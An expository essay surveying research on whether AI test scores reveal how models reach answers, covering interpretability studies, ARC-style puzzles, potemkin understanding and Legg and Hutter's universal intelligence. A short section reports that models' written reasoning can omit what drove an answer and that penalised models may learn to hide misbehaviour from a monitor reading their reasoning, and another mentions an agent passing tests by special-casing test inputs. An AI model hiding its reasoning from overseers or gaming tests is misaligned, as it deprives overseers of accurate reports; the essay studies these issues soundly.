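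Lindsey and colleagues also found a usable intermediate step in a geography question. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the researchers found features for Texas active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed those features and switched on the features for California, which they had identified from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this. But they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step path, so both routes contributed to the correct answer. Beckmann and Queloz, quoted in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, say that language models in general rely on "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms", some of which resemble understanding more than others.

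When Claude wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were often active before the line began. This too was unexpected, because the researchers had thought Claude wrote one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they substituted a different word before the line began in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the new word 70% of the time, and it often reworded the rest of the line to fit. No one could have learned whether Claude plans ahead from Vannacci's description of the mechanism as token prediction.

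These findings show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in these, they traced only a small part of the computation. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is now two years old.

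### The same score in training, different rules afterwards

A different internal route matters most to a tester if it leads to different answers later. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. A network could accept any string with as many opening as closing brackets, or it could also require proper nesting, so that no bracket closed before it had opened. The string "(())" passes both rules, "(()" fails both, and ")(" passes only the first. All million training examples either passed both rules or failed both, so both rules fit the training data equally well.

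Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. The researchers then tried 1,000 strings like ")(", on which the rules disagree. One group of networks accepted almost all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another group rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A small third group accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. These networks can't have been using this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have got half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings.

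Two networks with the same design could learn different rules because their random starting weights differed. To test whether a network's internal workings could predict which rule it had learned, the researchers examined its attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism picked out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, which a network would need to detect to check the nesting. Those networks usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings.

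But when the researchers disabled these parts of the attention mechanism, they found that some had been making the model less likely to follow the nesting rule. The pattern was a good sign that a model followed the rule, but it wasn't the mechanism behind it. A familiar-looking pattern inside a model may therefore help to predict its behaviour even if the obvious explanation of what the pattern does is wrong.

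The researchers could make these predictions because they had designed the task and knew the two main rules in advance. They could also have found the difference by entering ")(". Nobody has a list of all the rules a language model might be following, so it's much harder to know which input to try or what to look for inside the model.

### One skull from two networks

The brackets networks gave different answers when tested on the right inputs, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs look the same for every input. One, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked in each generation. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of each point as input and giving the point's colour as output. Kumar and colleagues took a second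 network with the same layout but random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, point by point. Each picture shows a network's output for every possible input, and the two pictures look identical, so an ordinary output test can't distinguish the networks.

Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so the researchers could see how the networks built up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves mirror each other from the early layers onwards, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, the mouth and the overall shape. In the trained copy, the patterns are irregular, and symmetry appears only in the last layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or one eye winked, but the picture was still a skull. Changing a single weight in the copy distorted the picture. The paper shows a selection of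 these variations, and the researchers also published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues say that the copy has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it stores what should be one piece of information, the shape of half a face, in several disconnected places. It is entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be separate. They compare it to badly organised software with the same logic copied and pasted into many files. They suspect that large language models have similar representations, and call the result "imposter intelligence".

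Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about language models than about the skull. They told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that someone had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things that person had. It correctly answered 9 on all three tries. When they changed the items to 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. This suggests GPT-3 didn't have a single method for adding up objects. GPT-4 gets both questions right. Kumar and colleagues say it may have acquired a single method, or may still be fractured and just cover more cases. That is reasonable, but if mistakes count as evidence of fracture and correct answers don't count against it, then the behaviour of these models can't refute the hypothesis. Refuting it would require examining their internals, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they found Claude using one addition feature in several kinds of text.

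Kumar and colleagues argue that the inside of a network matters even when its picture is perfect, because training changes the weights a little at a time. If small changes turn a skull into other plausible skulls, further training can build on them, whereas in the copy it would have to repair the damage from each change. The argument is plausible, but varying a weight by hand isn't the same as training the network on something new.

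Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the skull paper, provide more direct evidence. They trained a second network, a "unified factored organizer" (the UFO in their title), alongside the main one. The second network learns to compress the main network's activations, while the main network learns both to do its task and to make its activations easy to compress. Regular patterns compress better than irregular ones, so this encourages a tidier organisation. With this method they produced two networks that draw nearly the same butterfly, one of them with visibly more regular internals. When they applied the method to the division problem, the transformer learned to answer unseen questions in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with only the standard technique, weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

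Encouraging a tidier organisation seems to be able to make a network learn a general method sooner. However, the figure counts only the main network's steps, not the work of training the second network, and the task has fewer than 10,000 possible questions. Both versions also reached the general method in the end. Kumar and colleagues accept that large models might become organised in the same way without help if they train for long enough.

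### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had also learned the law of force that explains them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving round a sun and trained the transformer to predict a planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is an exact fit).

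The researchers trained the transformer a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. If it already represented the situation in Newton's terms, it should have needed very few examples. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They chose this test over trying to read the law from the transformer's activations, partly because what they found there might not reflect how it behaves on new data.

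They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. A comparison model given the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

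The comparison may be slightly unfair to the transformer. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the mass would have been hard to infer from positions alone, and the comparison model didn't have to infer it. But this can't easily explain the transformer's poor results in our own solar system, where it had some of the true forces to learn from. The study is good evidence that this transformer's skill at predicting orbits didn't carry over to a closely related task.

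Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for the cause in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined its activations and found that it had learned this only roughly. They simplified the task, gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

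The results depended on how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they could read the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the dimensions less well. This makes sense because Newton's physics can predict the next position from the last two, but two points don't determine an ellipse. So an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's forces, and Vafa and colleagues' result reflects one way of setting up the task rather than a general limit on transformers.

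The transformer that represented ellipses also made better predictions than the one that represented forces, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A tester who ranked the two by score would therefore have put the ellipse transformer first. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force transformer would do better in situations unlike its training. A passing star would be a good test, because it would pull the planet off its ellipse while Newton's law would still apply. However, a transformer trained only on systems with one sun might fail in either case.

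Researchers have a similar disagreement about models trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of legal moves, and in 2023 reported that they could read the state of the board from its activations. Their result is among the best-known evidence that models form an internal picture of their subject. Other researchers later found that such a model works out the board using a large collection of very specific rules, such as how three particular squares change after a move to a fourth.

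Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to write out the whole board. The boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had tracked enough of the game to do what their training rewarded. Vafa and colleagues also gave the models new tasks that depended on the board, such as saying which colour had more pieces. Some models made guesses from small amounts of new data that followed the true state of the board more closely, and these models generally learned the tasks better. Both findings can be right, because a model can hold information about the board without relying on it when it learns something new.

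### Many explanations of one network

All these studies assume that researchers can work out what a network is doing once they can see inside it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, and it computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and output 1 if either is true.

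The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the steps. They checked the matches with interventions, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

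The researchers had every weight in the network, but the evidence did not settle which simpler description of those weights was right. This resembles the difficulty with output tests, except that here the internal process was fully visible and still fit different explanations.

The numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, but the distinction wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know what method the network uses. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few cases to fit. When the researchers trained networks to do several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, and a language model does many tasks. But the number rose steeply in larger networks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they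 found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models could be different, but say that someone would have to show why.

One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. Physicists accept both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Li and colleagues take this view of their brackets networks, and their predictions were useful even where the obvious causal explanation was wrong. Another response is to require more of an explanation, for example that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. That would rule out some candidates, but perhaps still leave more than one.

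People could agree on how Claude adds 36 and 59 and still disagree about whether the process is intelligent or whether Claude understands addition. Block would want to know whether the process is rich enough, and Maudlin would want to know whether it is similar enough to what people do. Claude estimates the sum and works out its last digit at the same time, which people don't normally do. The worry that Claude's competence is narrow is easier to investigate, because researchers can check whether the same two paths handle longer numbers and what Claude does when its estimate is too far off for the last digit to correct it.

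## Can the pattern of a system's answers reveal how it produced them?

The pattern of a system's answers can often reveal how it produced them, if the tester chooses questions on which competing processes would produce different answers, errors or delays. Psychologists have used this method for decades because they couldn't observe mental processes directly.

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of objects made of blocks. Some pairs showed the same object at different angles, and others showed an object and its mirror image. People had to say whether the two objects were the same. The time they took rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees.

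Konigsberg (2026) explains in *Beyond Behavior* why the straight-line relationship between angle and response time matters. If people had compared lists of features, the angle should not have affected how long they took. If they had mentally rotated one object until it lined up with the other, a 120-degree turn should have added twice as much time as a 60-degree turn, and it did. Both methods give correct answers, so a test that recorded only accuracy could not have distinguished them.

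The experiment ruled out only some processes. Psychologists went on to argue about what form mental images take, with Pylyshyn among the main participants. According to Konigsberg, the rival models fitted the existing data equally well, and John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone might never be enough to tell some of them apart.

Timing is less useful with language models. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of a word it writes, however hard the question is, so a long delay mostly means a long answer or a busy server. Testers rely on errors instead, which often reveal more than correct answers do. Konigsberg gives the example of small children who say "goed". Adults don't say it, so the children must be applying a rule for the past tense.

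An error can also reveal a shortcut. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". A model could reach the correct answer, 190, by reasoning or by recognising a familiar type of problem, but one that answers 185 has almost certainly subtracted the five small kiwis, which suggests that it responded to the wording rather than the situation. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse.

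### AI benchmarks and behaviourism

Like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Konigsberg thinks AI researchers have repeated the mistake of behaviourism. In his view, Turing's game committed the field to treating behaviour as sufficient evidence of intelligence, so it was more than a practical shortcut. Benchmark designers inherited this commitment without discussing it. They label a test "reasoning", and people then take a high score as evidence of reasoning.

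In Konigsberg's formal statement of the problem, any output *o* has a set *M*(*o*) of mechanisms that could have produced it, and the tester sees only *o*. He concludes that no benchmark that uses only inputs and outputs, however well designed, can identify which mechanism produced an output.

That is true of a single output, but a test collects many. The system's mechanism must be able to produce all of them, so each well-chosen question can rule out some candidate mechanisms. The test may never leave only one, but it can rule out the explanation that worries a sceptic.

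Konigsberg's own evidence shows this. He cites a 2023 study in which researchers added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. He says the researchers had to step outside the behavioural framework to find this. But they changed the inputs and scored the outputs, which is still an output test. (The models are also three years old, so the size of the drop says little about current ones.)

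His recommendations are more moderate than his argument. He wants researchers to separate claims about performance from claims about ability. For example, "GPT-4 scores 86% on MMLU", a test covering 57 academic subjects, is a claim about performance, while "GPT-4 has broad language understanding" is a claim about ability and needs its own evidence. He also wants them to gather evidence about how a model produces its answers by examining its internals, disabling parts of it, altering its inputs and checking whether its skills carry over to other fields. He recommends following models through training too, because sudden jumps and characteristic mistakes may show how a model is learning.

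Finally, Konigsberg wants theories that predict how each mechanism would fail. For example, a tester could give a system some problems with a familiar structure but new content, and others with a new structure but familiar content. He expects a reasoner to cope with new content and struggle with new structure, and a memoriser to do the reverse. The prediction about the memoriser is doubtful, because a memoriser that recognised the content would probably repeat the answer to the old problem, which would now be wrong. Models made this mistake with the rewritten riddle about the surgeon, and a tester should look for it.

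Konigsberg considers four objections:

- Turing was right to avoid arguing about definitions. Konigsberg agrees that this helped engineers, just as behaviourism helped psychologists to become rigorous, but says it now stands in the way of scientific questions.
- We only need to know that a system works. He accepts this for the conditions in which someone has tested it. Once people use it in other conditions, how well it does will depend on its process.
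- Researchers can't yet read a model's internals well enough. He replies that psychologists didn't wait for brain scanners and learned a great deal from reaction times and errors.
- AI systems are nothing like human minds. He says he is comparing the methods of two fields, not the things they study.

The second reply is the most persuasive because it applies even to people who don't care whether a machine is intelligent. Konigsberg concedes that the analogy in the fourth reply has a limit. Psychologists agreed that people had mental processes and argued only about whether anyone could study them, but they still dispute whether anything in a neural network counts as reasoning.

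### Correct grids with unintended rules

One way to investigate how a system produced an answer is to ask it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2025 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to the ARC-AGI tests but simpler. The puzzles are built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". In each one, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models were asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words.

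The models received each grid as a table of numbers that stood for colours. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right when it could run code. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73%. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended. The figure was about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

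In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Each colour is represented by a number, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it depends on how the colours were numbered, which was arbitrary. Recolouring the puzzle could therefore make Claude's rule fail, while the intended rule would still work.

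Beger and colleagues checked whether the models' grids matched the rules the models stated, and found that they did in over 90% of the cases examined. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used its stated rule, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. A wrong grid can be more informative. In one puzzle, the solver should have removed the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest, using the colour numbers to break ties, and its grid was wrong. When a wrong grid is exactly what an odd rule would produce, the model very probably followed that rule.

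The percentages for people and models are not fully comparable, because people saw pictures, with no code numbers to mislead them. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with tables of numbers. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a stated rule describes a single attempt better than it describes the model in general.

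The grid scores were also misleading in the other direction, because they understated what the models had understood. When the models saw the puzzles as images, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini got 6% right but stated the rule for 24%.

Another way to detect a rule that gives the right answer by luck is to test it on more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tried them on models with downloadable weights. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids in as many as 24% of the puzzles. A model with the same 63% chance on every grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The successes therefore seem to have been concentrated in certain puzzles, as you would expect if a model had fully worked out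 some rules and only partly worked out others.

### Defining a concept and using it

A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable in this way, so a small set of questions can catch all of them.

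Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" as a smallest set of questions about a concept on which every incorrect interpretation a human might have would lead to at least one wrong answer. A person who answers all of them correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a language model may have an interpretation that no human would have, and it could answer the same questions correctly and fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. This is a formal version of the point that an exam score is weaker evidence of a machine's untested abilities than of a person's.

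To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They were wrong a little over 27% of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as 55% because its scale sets guessing at 100%. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

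This pattern would be surprising if one stored rule had produced both the definition and the example. The models probably used at least partly separate processes to explain a concept and to apply it, as Claude did when it explained addition by describing a method it hadn't used. However, the framework is built on the assumption that people don't behave like this. Many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan, so the failure rates don't show how much worse the models did than people would.

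Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, though none as recent as Astra. It tested whether a model could use the rule behind each of 400 puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test in five ways: write a program for it, recognise examples of it, create a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a finished grid.

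Newer models score clearly higher on accuracy than older ones did. The three named above solved 84–89% of these puzzles by the ordinary accuracy measure. But the five models passed all five checks on only 21–58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. The checks also changed the ranking. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on ordinary accuracy, 73% to 63%, but Kimi passed all five checks nearly twice as often.

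Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each check 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers tried to separate this effect from a real gap in understanding by using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every check. Running the five different checks once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single check five times exposed one in 20.2%. So most of the failures on these puzzles look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part comes from asking the model to use the rule in different ways.

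*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another check wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. This is weak evidence that models contradict themselves, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, and each check took place in a new conversation where the model couldn't see the program. A human comparison would help, but the researchers only confirmed that people could solve the new puzzles in the ordinary way, not that they could pass all five checks. On those 50 new puzzles, which were probably harder as well as unfamiliar, the models passed all five checks only 1–8% of the time.

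### Centaur without its instructions

Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, illustrates how a tester can separate two explanations of the same success. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) called it "a foundation model of human cognition" in *Centaur*. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they took its ability to reproduce human behaviour as a sign that it was in some way aligned with how people think.

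Centaur might predict participants' choices because it represents each task much as they do. Or it might have learned patterns of choice that are common to many experiments, such as returning to an option that has just given a reward, and it could use these without identifying the task. Under either explanation, Centaur should predict choices well when it is given the full instructions, so more experiments of the same kind wouldn't help much to choose between the two.

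Deleting the instructions or making them misleading does help reveal how a system produced its answers, because a participant who didn't know the aim would behave differently. In Liu and Ding's experiment, Centaur often answered as before, so habits probably explain much of its accuracy. Richardson and colleagues also cite a test of the opposite kind, in which slight changes of wording altered what a task meant to people but not to the model, and its answers no longer matched theirs.

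In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition" and notes that Centaur's creators toned down their original claim in the final published version.

### Why written reasoning doesn't settle it

A tester can't find out how a model reached its answer just by reading its written reasoning, because that reasoning is another output. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for text that people find convincing, and the model can produce both without accurately describing its computation.

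Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Konigsberg describes two ways of testing this. Turpin and colleagues gave models a misleading hint, such as a professor's suggestion that a certain option was correct. The hint changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning argued for those answers without mentioning the hint. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer depended on those steps, damaging them should have changed it, but often it didn't.

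Even given these experiments, a model may sometimes need its written reasoning to reach an answer. A person needs written steps to multiply two eight-digit numbers, but probably knows the answer to 7 × 8 before writing any out. Richardson and colleagues say that models are similar. When a task is too hard for a model to answer directly, it needs the written steps, and this makes it harder for the model to hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads them. Even then, the steps may omit some of what influenced the model.

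Training can make a model's written reasoning a more or less faithful account of how it reached its answer. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, it may learn to keep misbehaving without mentioning it. Testers therefore can't assume that written reasoning is reliable, but they can measure its reliability for a particular model and task by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

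### Seven features and four probes

Richardson and colleagues want to measure process directly. In their view, intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity. They divide the activity into seven features that they think a tester can look for in both people and machines. The last column of the table shows how they judge the coding agents of 2026, which write and run software over many steps.

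| Feature | What a tester would look for | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Failed attempts that shape the final answer | Carry it out |
| Temporal extension | Returning to earlier work and reworking it | Only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Noticing a badly posed question and holding off | Mostly only display it |
| Feedback with the medium | Changing course when the material resists, as when code fails | Carry it out |
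| Value-laden framing | Deciding which problem is worth solving | Absent |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Changing position because an objection is good | Absent |
| Formative dimension | Approaching the next problem differently because of the last | Only display it |

A system "only displays" a feature if its output makes the feature seem present when it isn't. For example, some systems have several copies of a model debate a question. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that, on average, a round of debate among similar models doesn't change their beliefs, so the exchange adds little beyond a majority vote.

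These are judgments based on other people's studies. To replace them with measurements, Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits", which would score a solver's behaviour throughout a task and not just its answer. One probe is a question phrased as if it had a single answer, but without the information needed to determine one. Another introduces new information halfway through to test whether the solver changes its approach. A third disputes the solver's answer to test whether the solver addresses the objection, gives in or just writes more. The last gives the solver a similar problem in a later session, with its stored record of the earlier one removed.

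The audits have been proposed but have no results so far, and parts of the proposal look more like a definition of intelligence than a way to detect it. A system that solved unfamiliar problems at the first attempt would have no failed attempts to show. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher than one with a better answer. Such scoring may be useful for studying learning, but it won't persuade someone who wants to know whether a system can cope with new tasks.

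Removing the stored record raises the question of whether it matters if a system remembers by changing its network or by reading its own notes. Brockman called this question a "detail". Richardson and colleagues think it matters, because an agent that looks up old solutions has a bigger store but may not approach new problems any differently. A fairer test might let the agent keep its notes but give it a problem that its old solutions don't solve.

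### Could a system imitate the process too?

An audit measures behaviour, so developers could train a model to behave in the way the audit rewards. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training can go in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people from machines.

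Researchers gave 30 short psychological tasks, including mental rotation, to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. The researchers then looked at how each participant behaved during the tasks. In a gambling task, for instance, they recorded how often a participant stayed with a deck of cards after a win or left it after a loss.

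Researchers trained a classifier to tell people from agents and measured how often it would rank a randomly chosen person and agent in the right order, where 50% is guessing. On the 13 matched tasks, it was right 55% of the time using the final scores and 88% using behaviour during the tasks. The researchers call these behavioural measures "process features", but they consist of clicks and choices visible from outside, so they are more detailed outputs that provide evidence about the internal process.

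The researchers then tried to fool a classifier on three of the tasks. It judged at most 20% of the original agents' runs to be human, compared with 44% of Centaur's. For models trained to copy people's individual choices on a task, the share was 42%. For models also trained to match the process features, it averaged 66%, and for the largest it was 90.5%. So a system can imitate these features when its developers know what they are.

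The imitation didn't carry over well to new features or tasks. When the classifier used features that the training had left out, the average fell from 66% to 39%. When the researchers trained a model on one task and tested it on another, it was 20%, hardly better than the 17% for models that had only copied choices. As in Shieber's defence of the Turing test, the tester is safest when developers can't predict the questions. But this experiment covered only three tasks, and Centaur, which had much broader training, did better than the models tested on a different task from the one they were trained on. More varied training might narrow the gap further.

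The classifier also tested for human habits, some of which are weaknesses. A machine that never forgets the middle of a list would be easy to tell from a human, but it would be no less capable. So these measures are poor evidence about whether a machine's competence is narrow.

### The case for behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that because AI agents act in changing environments, researchers should study them as they study animals and people, by observing and experimenting on their behaviour. They agree with Konigsberg that a score for the final outcome isn't enough, but they propose better behavioural tests, complemented by research on internals. They say a finding about a model's circuits is hard to turn into a description of what the model will do in other settings.

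Two agents can each change a buggy program so that it passes all its tests, one by writing special cases for the test inputs and the other by correcting the underlying fault. Both get the same outcome score, *M*, but they differ in a property that matters, *φ*, which here is whether the repair will work on other inputs. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as a further measurement, *B*, that always differs when *φ* does. In this example, *B* might be the size and structure of each agent's edits.

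In one case from robotics, researchers compared walking robots controlled by trained neural networks with robots that repeated a rhythm and ignored their sensors. The two did about equally well on standard benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks' performance dropped sharply, but the rhythm kept working. A critic who had looked inside and preferred the more sophisticated controller would have wrongly predicted that it would handle the noise better.

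A tester can't tell the Clock networks from the Pizza networks by their answers alone, but behavioural tests can in principle detect whether an ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Drawing on the study of animals, Cherep and colleagues warn that failing to detect an ability doesn't prove it is absent.

Knowing what to test is harder. The Yale Review describes a network that was highly accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training data. Anyone could have discovered this by covering the ruler and running the network again, without knowing how the network worked internally, but only if they already suspected that the ruler affected its answers.

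## Does testing how fast a system learns new tasks solve the problem?

Testing how fast a system learns new tasks solves part of the problem. A network that relies on rulers in photographs will probably fail at a game it has never seen, so a tester who uses new games doesn't have to guess which shortcut to look for. But a good result means much less if the system has practised on very similar games, and its outputs don't show how much it has practised.

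Two well-known formal definitions of machine intelligence both reward fast learning, but only one takes earlier practice into account.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, later tried to define intelligence for any machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and identified what most of them shared, an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this ability as an equation.

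In their set-up, an agent chooses actions one at a time, and after each action the environment sends back an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead will keep resting unless it sometimes climbs by accident.

The equation adds up how well an agent does in every environment:

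Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. The other terms are:

- V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ), the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but a trillion random digits almost never have a short program.
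- 2^(−K(μ)), the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that collects a reward of 0.9 in each adds about 0.0009 to its total from the first and about 0.0000009 from the second.

Legg and Hutter weighted environments unequally because nobody can average equally over infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the expected answer to an IQ test question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula also fits these numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal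 to Occam's razor.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, would get a very low score. It collects almost all the reward in chess, but chess has a tiny weight because it is complicated, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher by exploiting simple patterns in many environments. Speed of learning also affects the score, because an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and misses rewards while it finds out.

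The score depends only on behaviour, because V depends only on the agent's actions. Two weakly equivalent agents therefore have the same universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that they do "not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside", and they apply this to Block's lookup table. No finite table could cover an interaction that never ends, but a large enough one could come as close as you like to the highest possible score, and Legg and Hutter would call it extremely intelligent. In their view, understanding already raises the score if it improves performance somewhere, and is otherwise irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines.

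Nobody can calculate the score, however, because K is uncomputable. To be certain that a program is the shortest for an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. K also depends somewhat on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines but don't prove it.

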